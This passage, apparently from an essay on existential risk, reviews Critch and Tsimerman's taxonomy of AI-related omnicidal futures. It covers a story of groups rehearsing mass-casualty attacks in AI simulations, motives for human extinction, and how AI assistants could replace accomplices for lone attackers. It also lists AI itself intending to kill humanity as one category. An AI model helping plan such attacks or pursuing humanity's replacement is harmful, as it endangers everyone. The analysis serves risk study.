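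Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, sort events that kill all or almost all humans into five categories: killings intended by states, institutions, individuals or AI itself, and unintended events. An event counts as intentional even if the killers meant to kill only some people. The category for individuals covers small groups with AI assistants. R.I.S.E.'s plan would fit it if the plan had succeeded with AI, although the group wanted sixteen survivors. The taxonomy leaves out extinction through falling birth rates, which is the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement's method.

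They illustrate the category with a story in which cheap simulations of the world become popular, and users compete online to commit the most shocking simulated atrocities. Jokes about destroying humanity make it easier to hide a sincere wish to do so. Several groups rehearse an attack in simulation until they have removed its mistakes, then carry it out. Rehearsal would address a weakness of past plots, such as those of Aum, which failed repeatedly. But a simulation can only correct mistakes that it reproduces accurately, and much laboratory skill is hard to describe, let alone simulate. The story describes how such an attack might happen but gives no probability for it.

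The four motives they suggest are a desire for justice for past evils, including harm to the environment; a desire to end human suffering; a desire for AI to replace humanity and make a fresh start; and enjoyment of the power of killing everyone. The last motive resembles the hatred in some school shooters' writings more than any philosophy. The four only partly match the ideologies that Kallenborn and Ackerman consider plausible.

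Kallenborn and Ackerman treated ideology as central because a group needs a shared reason to act. A loner with a capable AI would not need one. If AI does replace accomplices, more of the risk would come from people with private delusions, personal grievances or a suicidal wish to kill everyone else too, so watching antinatalist forums or radical ecological groups would reveal fewer of the people who pose a threat.
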